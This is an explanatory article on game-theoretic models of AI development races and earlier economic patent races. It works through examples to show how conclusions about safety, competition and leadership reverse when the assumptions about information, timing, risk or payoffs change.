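# How conclusions of AI race models change sign when the assumptions change

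## What an AI race model is, and what it means for its conclusion to change sign

An AI race model is a small mathematical game in which rivals, usually firms or states, compete to be first to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and must trade safety against speed. Precautions take time, so a rival that skimps on them gets ahead but makes a disaster that would hurt everyone more likely. Researchers use these models to support policy advice, such as that governments should keep the number of competing projects small, or that it is dangerous for rivals to know too much about each other's progress.

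Such advice depends on the direction of an effect. For example, merging two projects makes the world safer if an additional competitor raises the risk of disaster, but does harm if an additional competitor lowers it. For several well-known claims, changing one assumption in the model is enough to reverse the direction. Explaining how this happens requires a few terms from game theory and one model worked through in full.

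### Games, equilibria and comparative statics

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each possible outcome. When the outcome depends partly on chance, players use the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which each action is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own action.

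*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates equilibrium with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The definition does not determine which equilibrium they will reach, or guarantee that players will like the result, and in race models they often do not.

A parameter is a number that the players take as given, such as how many rivals there are. A comparative static is the change in an equilibrium outcome when one parameter changes. For example, "more competitors raise the risk" is a comparative static with a positive sign. A sign reversal occurs when the same comparative static is positive in one version of a model and negative in another.

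### A worked example

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that much later work extends or disputes. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

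A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and all goes well, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes an enmity of 0.4 as regarding a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The capability range μ matters because safety can lower a team's score by at most one point. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh that point, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

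Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about information. Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own (no information), only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information). The no-information case is the easiest to solve, and Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

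Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its score goes up by ε, and since capabilities spread evenly over a range of width μ, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win at the same safety level is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ. But lowering safety also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Because the teams are alike, those cases have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

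In equilibrium the gain and the loss must balance. Setting es/μ equal to 1/n gives

s = μ/(en) when μ is below en, and s = 1 otherwise,

since safety cannot exceed 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Take the harshest rivalry, e = 1, and a capability range of μ = 1. Two teams then choose s = 1/2, and the risk is 0.5. Four teams choose s = 1/4, and the risk is 0.75. The reason lies in the two sides of the balance: the gain from cutting a corner stays the same as teams join, while the loss shrinks, because a team that seldom wins seldom pays for its own recklessness.

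For two teams, a safety level of s = 1/2 is an equilibrium because neither team gains by changing its level alone. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that drops to 0.4 wins 59.5 percent of the time and gets 0.238, while one that rises to 0.6 wins 40.5 percent of the time and gets 0.243. If both teams chose full safety, each would get 0.5, but a team could then get about 0.54 by dropping to 0.9. Suppose the teams start at full safety and take turns choosing the best response to the other's last choice. Safety falls from 1 to about 0.82, then 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57, and approaches 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

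The ratchet comes from how each team responds to the other. Actions are strategic complements when a player's best response to a rival doing more is also to do more, as when diners in a loud restaurant raise their voices to be heard. They are strategic substitutes when the best response is to do less, as when a diner stops waving for the waiter because someone else at the table has started. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, an article by the economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer. Safety levels in the two-team example are complements, and many of the sign changes depend on whether that holds.

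In the formula, wherever the risk is above zero, it rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as the capability range widens. Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge and building trust between them, and suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made the lessons conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

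### What a modeller can vary

Nearly every part of the example is a modelling choice. The paper mentions that the model could include imprecise information about capability, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, and a process that unfolds over time, but describes the simple version as good enough for useful insights. Later modellers have changed all of these assumptions and others.

Roussel and colleagues set the payoff from disaster at −C, where C may be larger than the value of winning, and let two states choose only between pausing (s = 1) and racing (s = 0.85). They find two patterns that they do not see in the earlier model. In one, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and in the other, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races. They probably give the payoffs too much credit for these patterns. Only the relative spacing of payoffs affects choices in such a game.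 If we rescale theirs so that disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W/(1 + C), where W is the advantage of winning. This is the earlier model's payoff with an enmity of W/(1 + C). Raising C is therefore equivalent to lowering enmity in the earlier model, so the new patterns must come from the other changes, such as the all-or-nothing choice and the element of luck in who wins.

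Models that differ in symmetry often differ in timing too. Armstrong's teams are alike until they draw their capabilities, and each chooses once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a leader and a laggard gain knowledge by chance and decide each period whether to deploy the technology or wait until they understand it better. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. The threat of a later race can then keep the firms from racing now, which is impossible in a game that ends after one move.

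The modeller also chooses a solution concept, the rule that determines which outcomes count as the model's predictions. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria at intermediate levels of danger. When there are several equilibria, the modeller has to report them all or select one. Stafford and colleagues select the one with the lowest risk, so their comparative statics describe the best case, and rivals who fail to coordinate on that equilibrium may behave differently.

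The risk function, which turns the players' choices into a probability of disaster, varies at least as much. In the worked example, it depends only on the winner's safety level. Fudenberg and Koh's game uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate is zero until the more advanced firm gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, and then it stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also uses a hazard rate and gives the example that 1 percent a month for a year comes to a probability of about 11 percent.

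Even the value of delay can change sign with the risk function. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each level. Gan shows that delay increases total risk if the danger comes only from systems in use and is equally great at every level before safety knowledge reduces it. In the paper's baseline, where danger grows with capability and half of it comes from training stronger models, delay lowers total risk.

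The last assumption about the players is what information they have, meaning who knows whose capability and when. The modeller must also choose which outcome to measure.

### Overall risk, conditional risk and welfare

In the worked example some team always builds the AI, so there is a single probability of disaster. Many other models leave open whether or when anyone will build it, so they have two. Conditional risk is the probability of disaster given that somebody builds the technology. Overall risk also accounts for the chance that somebody builds it, at all or by some date. A policy might cut conditional risk from 20 to 15 percent but speed up development, raising the chance that the technology arrives within ten years from 50 to 80 percent. Overall risk in that decade would then rise from 10 to 12 percent. Two analysts could correctly report opposite signs for this policy if one measured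 conditional risk and the other measured overall risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI. The effect on conditional risk, the risk from AGI once it arrives, changes sign at a critical number of firms. Where more resources make AGI safer once it arrives, they also make it arrive sooner, so the risk over the next few years may rise or fall.

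One player's conduct can also be a poor guide to the total risk. In one variant of Gan's model, each laboratory can devote a smaller share of its computing power to research as more laboratories join the race, while the total risk rises. Stafford and colleagues distinguish the risk of a single attempt at deployment from the risk that the race ever ends in disaster, because making each attempt safer can tempt rivals into bolder attempts.

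Welfare, the value of the outcome to the people concerned, is yet another measure. Bova and colleagues compute it for the firms in Armstrong's model. Each firm's expected payoff is the probability that nothing goes wrong, multiplied by 1 − e(n − 1)/n. For two firms with e = 1 and μ = 1, this gives the 0.25 found above. They then study a windfall clause, a pledge by every firm to give part of the prize to good causes if it wins. If the firms pledge all of it, winning is worth no more than losing, so no firm has a reason to cut corners. In the two-firm example, this pledge reduces the risk from 0.5 to zero. Whether the firms benefit depends on how they feel about the good causes. If they regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, each firm's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.6. If they regard it as 80 percent as bad, the payoff falls to 0.2, so both firms are worse off even though the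 race is safer.

The conclusion also depends on whose welfare the modeller counts. Gan compares racing with a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, and notes that this rule is not a social optimum because it omits consumers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. Firms can also race without expecting to benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above the critical number of firms in their model, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

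### When a different answer is a reversal

Two models can disagree without any sign changing. If the enmity in the worked example is halved to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, the risk is zero with two teams and 0.5 with four, instead of 0.5 and 0.75. More teams still mean more risk, which is still a reason to merge them. At μ = 4 and full enmity, adding teams has no effect on risk up to four teams, because all of them choose complete safety.

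Sometimes the sign depends on an explicit parameter of the model. When each of Armstrong's teams knows only its own capability, extra teams raise the risk if μ is small and can lower it if μ is large. Stafford and colleagues report that most parameters in their model behave like this. The exception is enmity, which raises the risk whenever increasing it has an effect. A conditional result of this kind is still useful because a policymaker can learn from it what to find out before acting, though the value of something like μ may be very hard to determine.

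The sign can also depend on a modelling choice that has no parameter, which makes the dependence hard to detect. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify two such choices in Armstrong's model. The team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Varying n, e and μ would not reveal that either assumption mattered, so Emery and colleagues gave each one a parameter. One is decisiveness, m, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite. At moderate values of m, the original finding that public information is more dangerous than private information often reverses.

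Researchers may expect a conclusion from one model to keep its sign in another. Based on Armstrong's results, Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more players would leave less room for a stable moratorium and that more uncertainty about who is ahead would leave more room, and they leave both conjectures for future work. But luck affects who wins in their own game, and this can overturn the earlier result about information, so the conjecture about uncertainty needs to be derived again for their game before anyone relies on it.

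## Patent races: whether rivals spur research, and whether the leader stays ahead

Economists began studying patent races in the late 1970s, decades before anyone modelled a race to build AI. In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to make a discovery wins a patent and most of the profit. These models leave out disasters and safety levels, but as in the AI models that descend from them, rivals choose how hard to compete for a prize that only one of them can have. Economists wanted to know whether an additional rival makes each firm compete harder, and whether the leader stays ahead. They ran into the same difficulty as with AI race models, because similar-looking models gave opposite answers to both questions.

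The answers mattered for competition policy. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) contrasts the tradition of Adam Smith, whose followers recommend restraining monopoly, with the view of Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms innovate because they hope for temporary monopoly profit. If Schumpeter was right, a policy that removes this profit may also remove the innovation.

### Whether another rival makes each firm spend more

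In Loury's model, n identical firms each make a single payment, x, at the start of the race. The payment buys a hazard rate h(x), which here is a rate of discovery instead of disaster. More money buys a higher hazard rate, but beyond some point each extra unit of money buys less than the one before. The winner gets a prize worth V on the day of the discovery, and the losers get nothing. Write a for the combined hazard rate of a firm's rivals, and r for the discount rate, which measures how fast money loses value by arriving later. Each firm then maximises

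V·h(x)/(r + h(x) + a) − x.

The fraction reflects the firm's share of the total hazard rate, with r added underneath because the prize comes later. The firm should spend until the last unit of money brings in exactly one unit of expected prize. Differentiating with respect to x gives this first-order condition:

V·h′(x)·(r + a)/(r + a + h(x))² = 1,

where h′(x) is the extra hazard rate that the last unit of money buys. To see what a further rival does, hold x fixed and raise a. The left side goes up if r + a is smaller than h(x), and down if it is larger. A firm facing at least one identical rival has an a of at least h(x), so for that firm the left side always goes down. The last unit of money no longer pays for itself, and the firm spends less.

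If a firm has no rivals, hurrying only brings forward a discovery it would have made anyway, which is worth little when the discount rate r is low. Once there is a rival, hurrying can also win a prize that would have gone to someone else, so the first rival can raise the firm's spending. Each further rival mostly makes it less likely that this spending will earn anything.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed when the firms pay. Their firms spend x per unit of time and stop as soon as anyone makes the discovery. They may also pay a fixed cost at the outset, which we can set to zero. Each firm now maximises

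(V·h(x) − x)/(r + h(x) + a),

and the first-order condition is

(r + a)(V·h′(x) − 1) = h(x) − x·h′(x).

John Vickers, an economist whose doctoral thesis reviewed both models, wrote the condition in a form that is easier to interpret. In the notation used here, the version in Vickers (1985), *Patent Races and Market Structure*, becomes

1/h′(x) = V − Π,

where Π is the firm's expected profit from being in the race. The left side is the cost of a slightly higher hazard rate, which increases with x. The right side is what the firm gains by winning now, namely the prize minus the value of the place in the race that it gives up. A further rival makes that place less valuable, so the gain from winning goes up and the firm spends more.

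An example with h(x) = √x, V = 10 and r = 0.1 shows the size of the two effects. Time is in years. The last row gives the expected total spending of each firm in Lee and Wilde's model, discounted to the start of the race.

| Each firm's choice | One firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loury: single payment | 0.53 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Loury: hazard rate | 0.73 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Lee and Wilde: spending per year | 0.82 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
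| Lee and Wilde: hazard rate | 0.90 | 3.37 | 4.01 |
| Lee and Wilde: expected total bill | 0.81 | 1.66 | 1.33 |

When a third firm joins a two-firm race, each firm's spending falls by about an eighth in Loury's model but rises by more than 40 percent in Lee and Wilde's. Spending rises in Lee and Wilde's model because the third firm lowers the value of being in the race from 3.27 to 1.98, which raises the gain from winning from 6.73 to 8.02. Discovery comes sooner in both models because three firms have a higher combined hazard rate than two.

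The results differ because of when the firm pays for research. In Loury's model, the firm pays for its whole research programme upfront, so it has already spent the money if a rival wins. In Lee and Wilde's model, the firm pays as it goes and stops when a rival wins. A stronger rival therefore shortens the time the firm must sustain a high rate of spending, and also makes winning more urgent.

Vickers objected to calling the two results opposites, because Loury's x is a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's is a rate. Reinganum had already pointed out that a firm's expected total spending in Lee and Wilde's model may well fall when rivals join, since the race ends sooner. In the example, it falls from 1.66 to 1.33 (last row of the table). A third firm therefore lowers each firm's total spending in both models, but the models still give opposite results for each firm's hazard rate, which means the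 same thing in both.

Lee and Wilde also checked which of Loury's other conclusions depended on the timing of costs. Loury had found that when research has increasing returns at first, and firms keep entering until none expects a profit, each firm ends up too small to do research at the lowest cost per unit of hazard rate. With continuing costs, each firm ends up too large instead. Loury's other findings still held with continuing costs. For a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society, and free entry brings in too many firms. Both results occur because a firm ignores the harm it does to its rivals' chances.

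Real research has both upfront and ongoing costs. Vickers sketched a model in which firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until someone wins, and found that another rival could raise or lower either kind of spending. The direction of the effect would be just as ambiguous in a model of AI development, where a company pays for much of a data centre in advance but pays for staff and electricity as it goes.

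### Why an incumbent might outbid an entrant, or let it win

The firms in the models so far have been identical, but often one firm already dominates the market, and the race decides whether it stays dominant. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. An incumbent's incentive depends almost entirely on the profit it would earn without investing, and two well-known models differ in their assumptions about that profit.

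Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) treated the race as an auction in which the highest bidder gets the patent and only the winner pays. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 if it keeps its monopoly, and each firm earns 40 if the entrant gets the patent and they share the market. The entrant will bid up to 40. The incumbent would lose 60 if the entrant won, so it can outbid the entrant. If it wins at a price of about 40, it keeps about 60, which is more than the 40 it would earn by sharing the market. It may buy the patent even if it doesn't intend to use it.

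The result requires only that a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together, which is usually true because competition drives prices down. Economists call this the efficiency effect, though "efficiency" here means extracting profit, which may be bad for customers. The effect gives the incumbent the stronger motive to win, so the incumbent always wins a deterministic auction.

Kenneth Arrow described an opposing force in 1962. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarises it as the replacement effect: a monopolist that innovates destroys part of its own existing profit. An entrant has no such profit to lose. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the replacement effect never weakens the incumbent's bid, because someone will get the patent immediately and the old profit will end either way.

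Jennifer Reinganum (1983) brought the replacement effect back by making the date of discovery uncertain. In her model, two firms race as in Lee and Wilde's, but one of them, the incumbent, earns a profit of π a year until someone makes the discovery. The innovation is drastic, meaning so much better than the old technology that the winner takes the whole market. Both firms follow the rule derived above, 1/h′(x) = V − Π. The incumbent has the higher Π because it collects π while it waits, so it gains less by winning and spends less.

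Vickers proved this by contradiction. Suppose the incumbent spent at least as much as the entrant. By the rule, its expected profit could then be no higher than the entrant's. But if the incumbent copied the entrant's spending, it would have the same chance of winning and would also earn the old profit, so it would do strictly better than the entrant. The incumbent must therefore spend less than the entrant.

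The replacement effect matters more when the race lasts longer. In a version of the earlier example, the prize is a monopoly worth 1 a year for ever (10 in total, at a discount rate of 0.1), and the incumbent starts with a profit of 0.5 a year. The incumbent spends 11.1 and the entrant 11.3, so the incumbent wins 49.8 percent of the time. The discovery arrives in about eight weeks on average, so the incumbent has little old profit to lose. If a given amount of spending produced only a tenth of the hazard rate, the race would last about 14 years, and the incumbent's chance of winning would drop to 41 percent.

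But uncertainty alone does not reverse Gilbert and Newbery's result. Suppose the new technology is no better than the old one, so winning the patent only lets the entrant into the market. With the auction's profits divided by ten, the incumbent's monopoly is worth 10, and each firm gets 4 if the entrant wins. In the fast race, the incumbent now spends 3.2 against the entrant's 2.1 and wins 55 percent of the time. In the slow race, it wins only 20 percent of the time, because an entrant that would need several decades to succeed poses little threat. Profits and uncertainty are the same in both races, so the difference comes from how productive research is.

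Reinganum had shown more generally that the entrant spends more than the incumbent if the innovation is drastic or close to it. For smaller improvements, the efficiency effect strengthens the incumbent's incentive to spend and may lead it to outspend the entrant.

### The dispute in the *American Economic Review*

Gilbert and Newbery's article drew two replies, and the exchange in the same journal makes it unusually clear which assumptions the conclusions depended on.

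Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that firms could not sell patents. If they can, an entrant that wins the patent gains more by selling it to the incumbent than by competing. For example, if a monopoly earns 100 and two rivals earn 40 each, a sale raises the firms' combined profit by 20. Splitting that gain equally gives a price of 50. The incumbent will then bid up to 50 in the race, since it can buy the patent for 50 if it loses, and the entrant will also bid up to 50, since it can sell the patent for that much. The incumbent therefore no longer has an advantage, and the firm that is better at research wins.

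Gilbert and Newbery replied that firms able to trade patents should also be able to trade the things that go into research. An incumbent that was worse at research could buy what made its rival better, and then win the patent as before. Vickers sided mainly with Gilbert and Newbery, arguing that competition authorities would probably block a sale that restored a monopoly and that incumbents are often at least as good at research as newcomers. These judgements about law and industry would have to be made again for each market.

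In her 1983 article, Reinganum attributed the difference between her result and Gilbert and Newbery's to uncertainty, at least for sufficiently radical innovations. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves mattered more. They had assumed that the incumbent could commit first, while Reinganum's firms chose at the same time. To support this, they constructed an example in which discovery was certain, both firms moved at once, and the entrant was more likely to win.

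Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied that there was an equally good case for letting the entrant move first, because the incumbent may not know the entrant exists until it invests. Vickers thought both sides had a valid point. The incumbent's wish to prolong its current profit does not depend on who moves first, but an incumbent that could commit in advance might keep the entrant out even when discovery is uncertain.

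Vickers also found that the incumbent does better by moving second if both firms lose whatever they spend, as they do in real research. An incumbent that moves first has to spend 40 to discourage the entrant. But if the entrant moves first, it spends nothing, because it knows that the incumbent would top any bid it could afford, and the incumbent then wins for almost nothing. This is an unexpected result for a model of a race, and Vickers attributed it to giving each firm only one move.

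Etro's later paper, *Innovation by Leaders*, assumes that the incumbent commits to its investment first and that any number of outsiders may then enter. Under these assumptions, the replacement effect vanishes and the incumbent invests more than any outsider. When the incumbent does more research, fewer outsiders find it worthwhile to enter, so the discovery comes no sooner and the incumbent's existing profit lasts just as long.

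An entrant benefits from having several routes into the market. Vickers considered an incumbent that must win all N patents to keep out a rival that needs only one. The rival would pay 40 for any of them, so the incumbent must spend 40N to protect 60, which is worthwhile for one patent but not for two.

Whether the leader stays ahead can also depend on what the firms know. Awaya and Krishna (2019) model an established firm that knows more than a startup about whether an innovation is feasible. They find an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often, because the established firm's better information weakens its incentive to learn from what the startup does.

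### Races in which a firm can be ahead

In all these models, firms choose their spending once, and past research doesn't bring them any closer to the discovery. A firm that has searched for ten years without success has the same chance of succeeding tomorrow as one that started today. Economists call this property memorylessness. It simplifies the mathematics, but it also means that no firm can be ahead of another.

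In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's hazard rate grows with the time it has spent on research. Either of two firms could expect a profit if it did the research alone, but both would expect a loss if neither dropped out. One firm starts earlier, and the other drops out at once, however small the head start.

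The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. If both firms kept going, the one that started earlier would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from then on, even against a rival. It would then stay in whatever the other firm did, and the other firm, still expecting a loss, would drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime and gives up, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

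This outcome depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues relaxed that assumption in two ways. In one version, research has two stages, so a follower who is lucky in the first can jump ahead. In the other, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Each period, a firm can advance one step cheaply or two steps at more than twice the cost, without knowing what its rival is doing. If the firms are level and near enough to the finish, both take two steps, while a firm two steps behind drops out.

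A follower who is only one step behind can sometimes still win. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20, and the leader has one step left and the follower two. If the follower were sure to give up, the leader would take a single step. But then the follower could draw level by sprinting, which means taking two steps at once, and would have an even chance of the prize. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The leader sprints 60 percent of the time, and the follower drops out 76 percent of the time and sprints otherwise. The follower wins in about 5 percent of cases. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress gets shorter, the follower loses the chance to catch up unseen, and any lead becomes decisive again.

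Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion for a race in which progress involves no luck and the players take turns. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival makes a difference only in the first stage, if at all. A player that is further from the finish can still win if it values the prize more, is more patient or makes progress more efficiently.

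Luck in each stage makes the result less extreme without changing which firm has the advantage. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) extends Lee and Wilde's model to two stages of equal difficulty. Grossman and Shapiro proved that a firm that has completed the first stage spends more than one that has not, and that both spend more if the follower catches up. The leader spends more because its next success wins the whole prize, while the follower's next success only brings a tie, which is worth less than half the prize because both firms must then keep spending to compete.

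With the numbers used earlier (h(x) = √x, V = 10, r = 0.1), each firm starts by spending 3.2 a year. When one completes the first stage, it raises its spending to 4.0 and the other cuts back to 1.6. If the laggard catches up, both raise their spending to 11.3. The firm that takes the lead goes on to win about 81 percent of the time. Grossman and Shapiro's simulations suggest that this is the typical pattern, although in some of them the new leader cuts its spending because its rival has become less of a threat.

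In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers later studied longer races that involve luck. They found that the leader again makes the greater effort, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Economists call a leader's tendency to outspend its rival, and so extend its lead, "increasing dominance". In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose a risky line of research over a safer one that needs the same effort on average.

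### When past work lets the leader relax

Multi-stage models in which success is partly random are usually still memoryless within each stage. A firm keeps its progress from finished stages, but months of work on an unfinished stage don't raise its chance of completing that stage. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets this work raise the firm's chance of success, and the follower then outspends the leader.

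In Doraszelski's model, each firm has a stock of knowledge, z. Research effort u adds to it, and some of it may be lost over time, for instance when staff leave. The firm's hazard rate is

λu + γz^ψ,

where λ measures how much present effort helps, γ measures how much accumulated knowledge helps, and ψ determines whether each further unit of knowledge helps more or less than the last. Setting γ to zero brings back the memoryless race. The equations have no general solution on paper, so Doraszelski solved them numerically.

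When γ is positive, a firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little today, so it can ease off. A firm with a small stock has to make up for it with effort, and as the race goes on the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Early in the race, though, the follower may work less hard than the leader if knowledge has increasing returns (ψ above 1). In the multi-stage models, total spending tends to be highest when the firms are level, but that is not always the case here.

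This reverses which firm tries harder, but not necessarily which firm wins. A follower can spend more than the leader and still have the lower hazard rate, because the leader has its past work to draw on. In the models of increasing dominance, the race is largely over once one firm falls behind, whereas in Doraszelski's model the firms may keep competing to the end. The predicted behaviour of a laggard in an AI race will therefore depend on whether past research adds to the chance of success by itself or only counts once it has produced a milestone.

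Vickers modelled a sequence of patent races between two firms and found that fierce competition in selling the product tends to make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can let the firms take turns in the lead.

### What the evidence favours

Doraszelski's examples of laggards fighting back include the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. Celera, which had started as the underdog, still completed a draft in 2000, ahead of the project. The case fits poorly with models in which a small lead decides the race, but both sides had unusual motives, and only one of them was a company.

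Doraszelski cites four statistical studies, published between 1973 and 1997, as evidence that the firm that is behind tries to catch up in at least some cases. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* adds work by Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), and reports that challengers tend to have a stronger incentive to innovate than defenders. Reinganum's model predicts this for radical innovations, but the finding also agrees with Doraszelski's model, so it does not establish which mechanism is responsible. Such data may also overstate how often lagging firms try to catch up, because a firm that gave up immediately would leave little evidence that it had been in a race. Etro starts from the opposite impression, that incumbent monopolists do a great deal of research.

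Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows who is ahead and by how much. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people play the multi-stage race of Harris and Vickers. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, as the theory predicts, but this may only have reflected a general habit of investing more after making progress. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the predicted way. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, and the races did not turn into near-monopolies as the gap widened. Since the players faced the model's own rules, a missing assumption about knowledge or patents cannot explain the discrepancy. The model is probably wrong to assume that people work out an equilibrium and play it.

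## Do more competitors raise the risk?

Patent race models differ on whether another rival makes each firm try harder. In an AI race, trying harder usually means taking less care, so another rival could make a disaster more likely. In the no-information case worked through earlier, it always does wherever there is any risk. But teams in that case do not know even their own capability, and the result can change when they do.

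### When each team knows its own capability

Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', and chooses a safety level s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, so the most capable team wins. A team with capability x therefore wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

If the team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it takes on extra danger in the cases it would have won anyway. The expected loss is ε(x/μ)^(n−1). In return, it overtakes any rival that is only slightly more capable. A rival's score rises by 1 − s′(x) for each unit of capability, where s′(x) is the slope of the safety rule, so the team now beats rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable than itself. Its chance of winning goes up by

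ε(n − 1)x^(n−2)/((1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)).

As before, winning instead of a rival at the same safety level is worth es. Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling common factors leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through the origin solves this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1) when x is below en − e + 1, and s(x) = 1 otherwise.

The quantity en − e + 1 is therefore a threshold, the capability at which a team can afford complete safety. Each extra team raises it by e. To get the overall probability of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner. The result is

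1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below the threshold, and

(en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) when μ is at or above it.

At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. The formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| Capability range μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

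Five teams are more dangerous than two until μ reaches about 3.8, and safer beyond that.

Adding teams has two opposing effects on risk. Any given team becomes less careful. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8 against one rival but only 0.4 against four. However, the winner is likely to be more capable because it comes from a larger field, and more capable teams take fewer risks. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of two thirds of μ, and the most capable of five has an average of five sixths of μ.

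At μ = 4 the two effects nearly cancel. With two teams, the winner falls below the threshold 14 percent of the time, and the risk then averages one third. With five teams, the winner falls below the higher threshold 24 percent of the time, but the risk then averages one sixth, because the best of five is usually close to the threshold. As μ grows further, the chance that all five teams are weak becomes much smaller than the chance that both of two are, and the larger field is clearly safer.

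Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Only in the body of the paper do they add that extra teams reduce the danger when μ is higher, while certainly increasing it when μ is low. The claim about low μ is too strong, because under their own formula a third team lowers the risk at any value of μ if enmity is below one seventh. With e = 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 0.394 to 0.375. Teams with such low enmity hardly mind losing, so another rival barely changes how careful they are, and the main effect is that the winner is more capable.

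Armstrong and colleagues still recommend mergers. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to ensure that the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities. In their model, more teams always mean more risk if every team's capability is public.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong's model, teams have no budgets, and a precaution lowers a team's score by the same amount however rich the team is. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms split a limited budget between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

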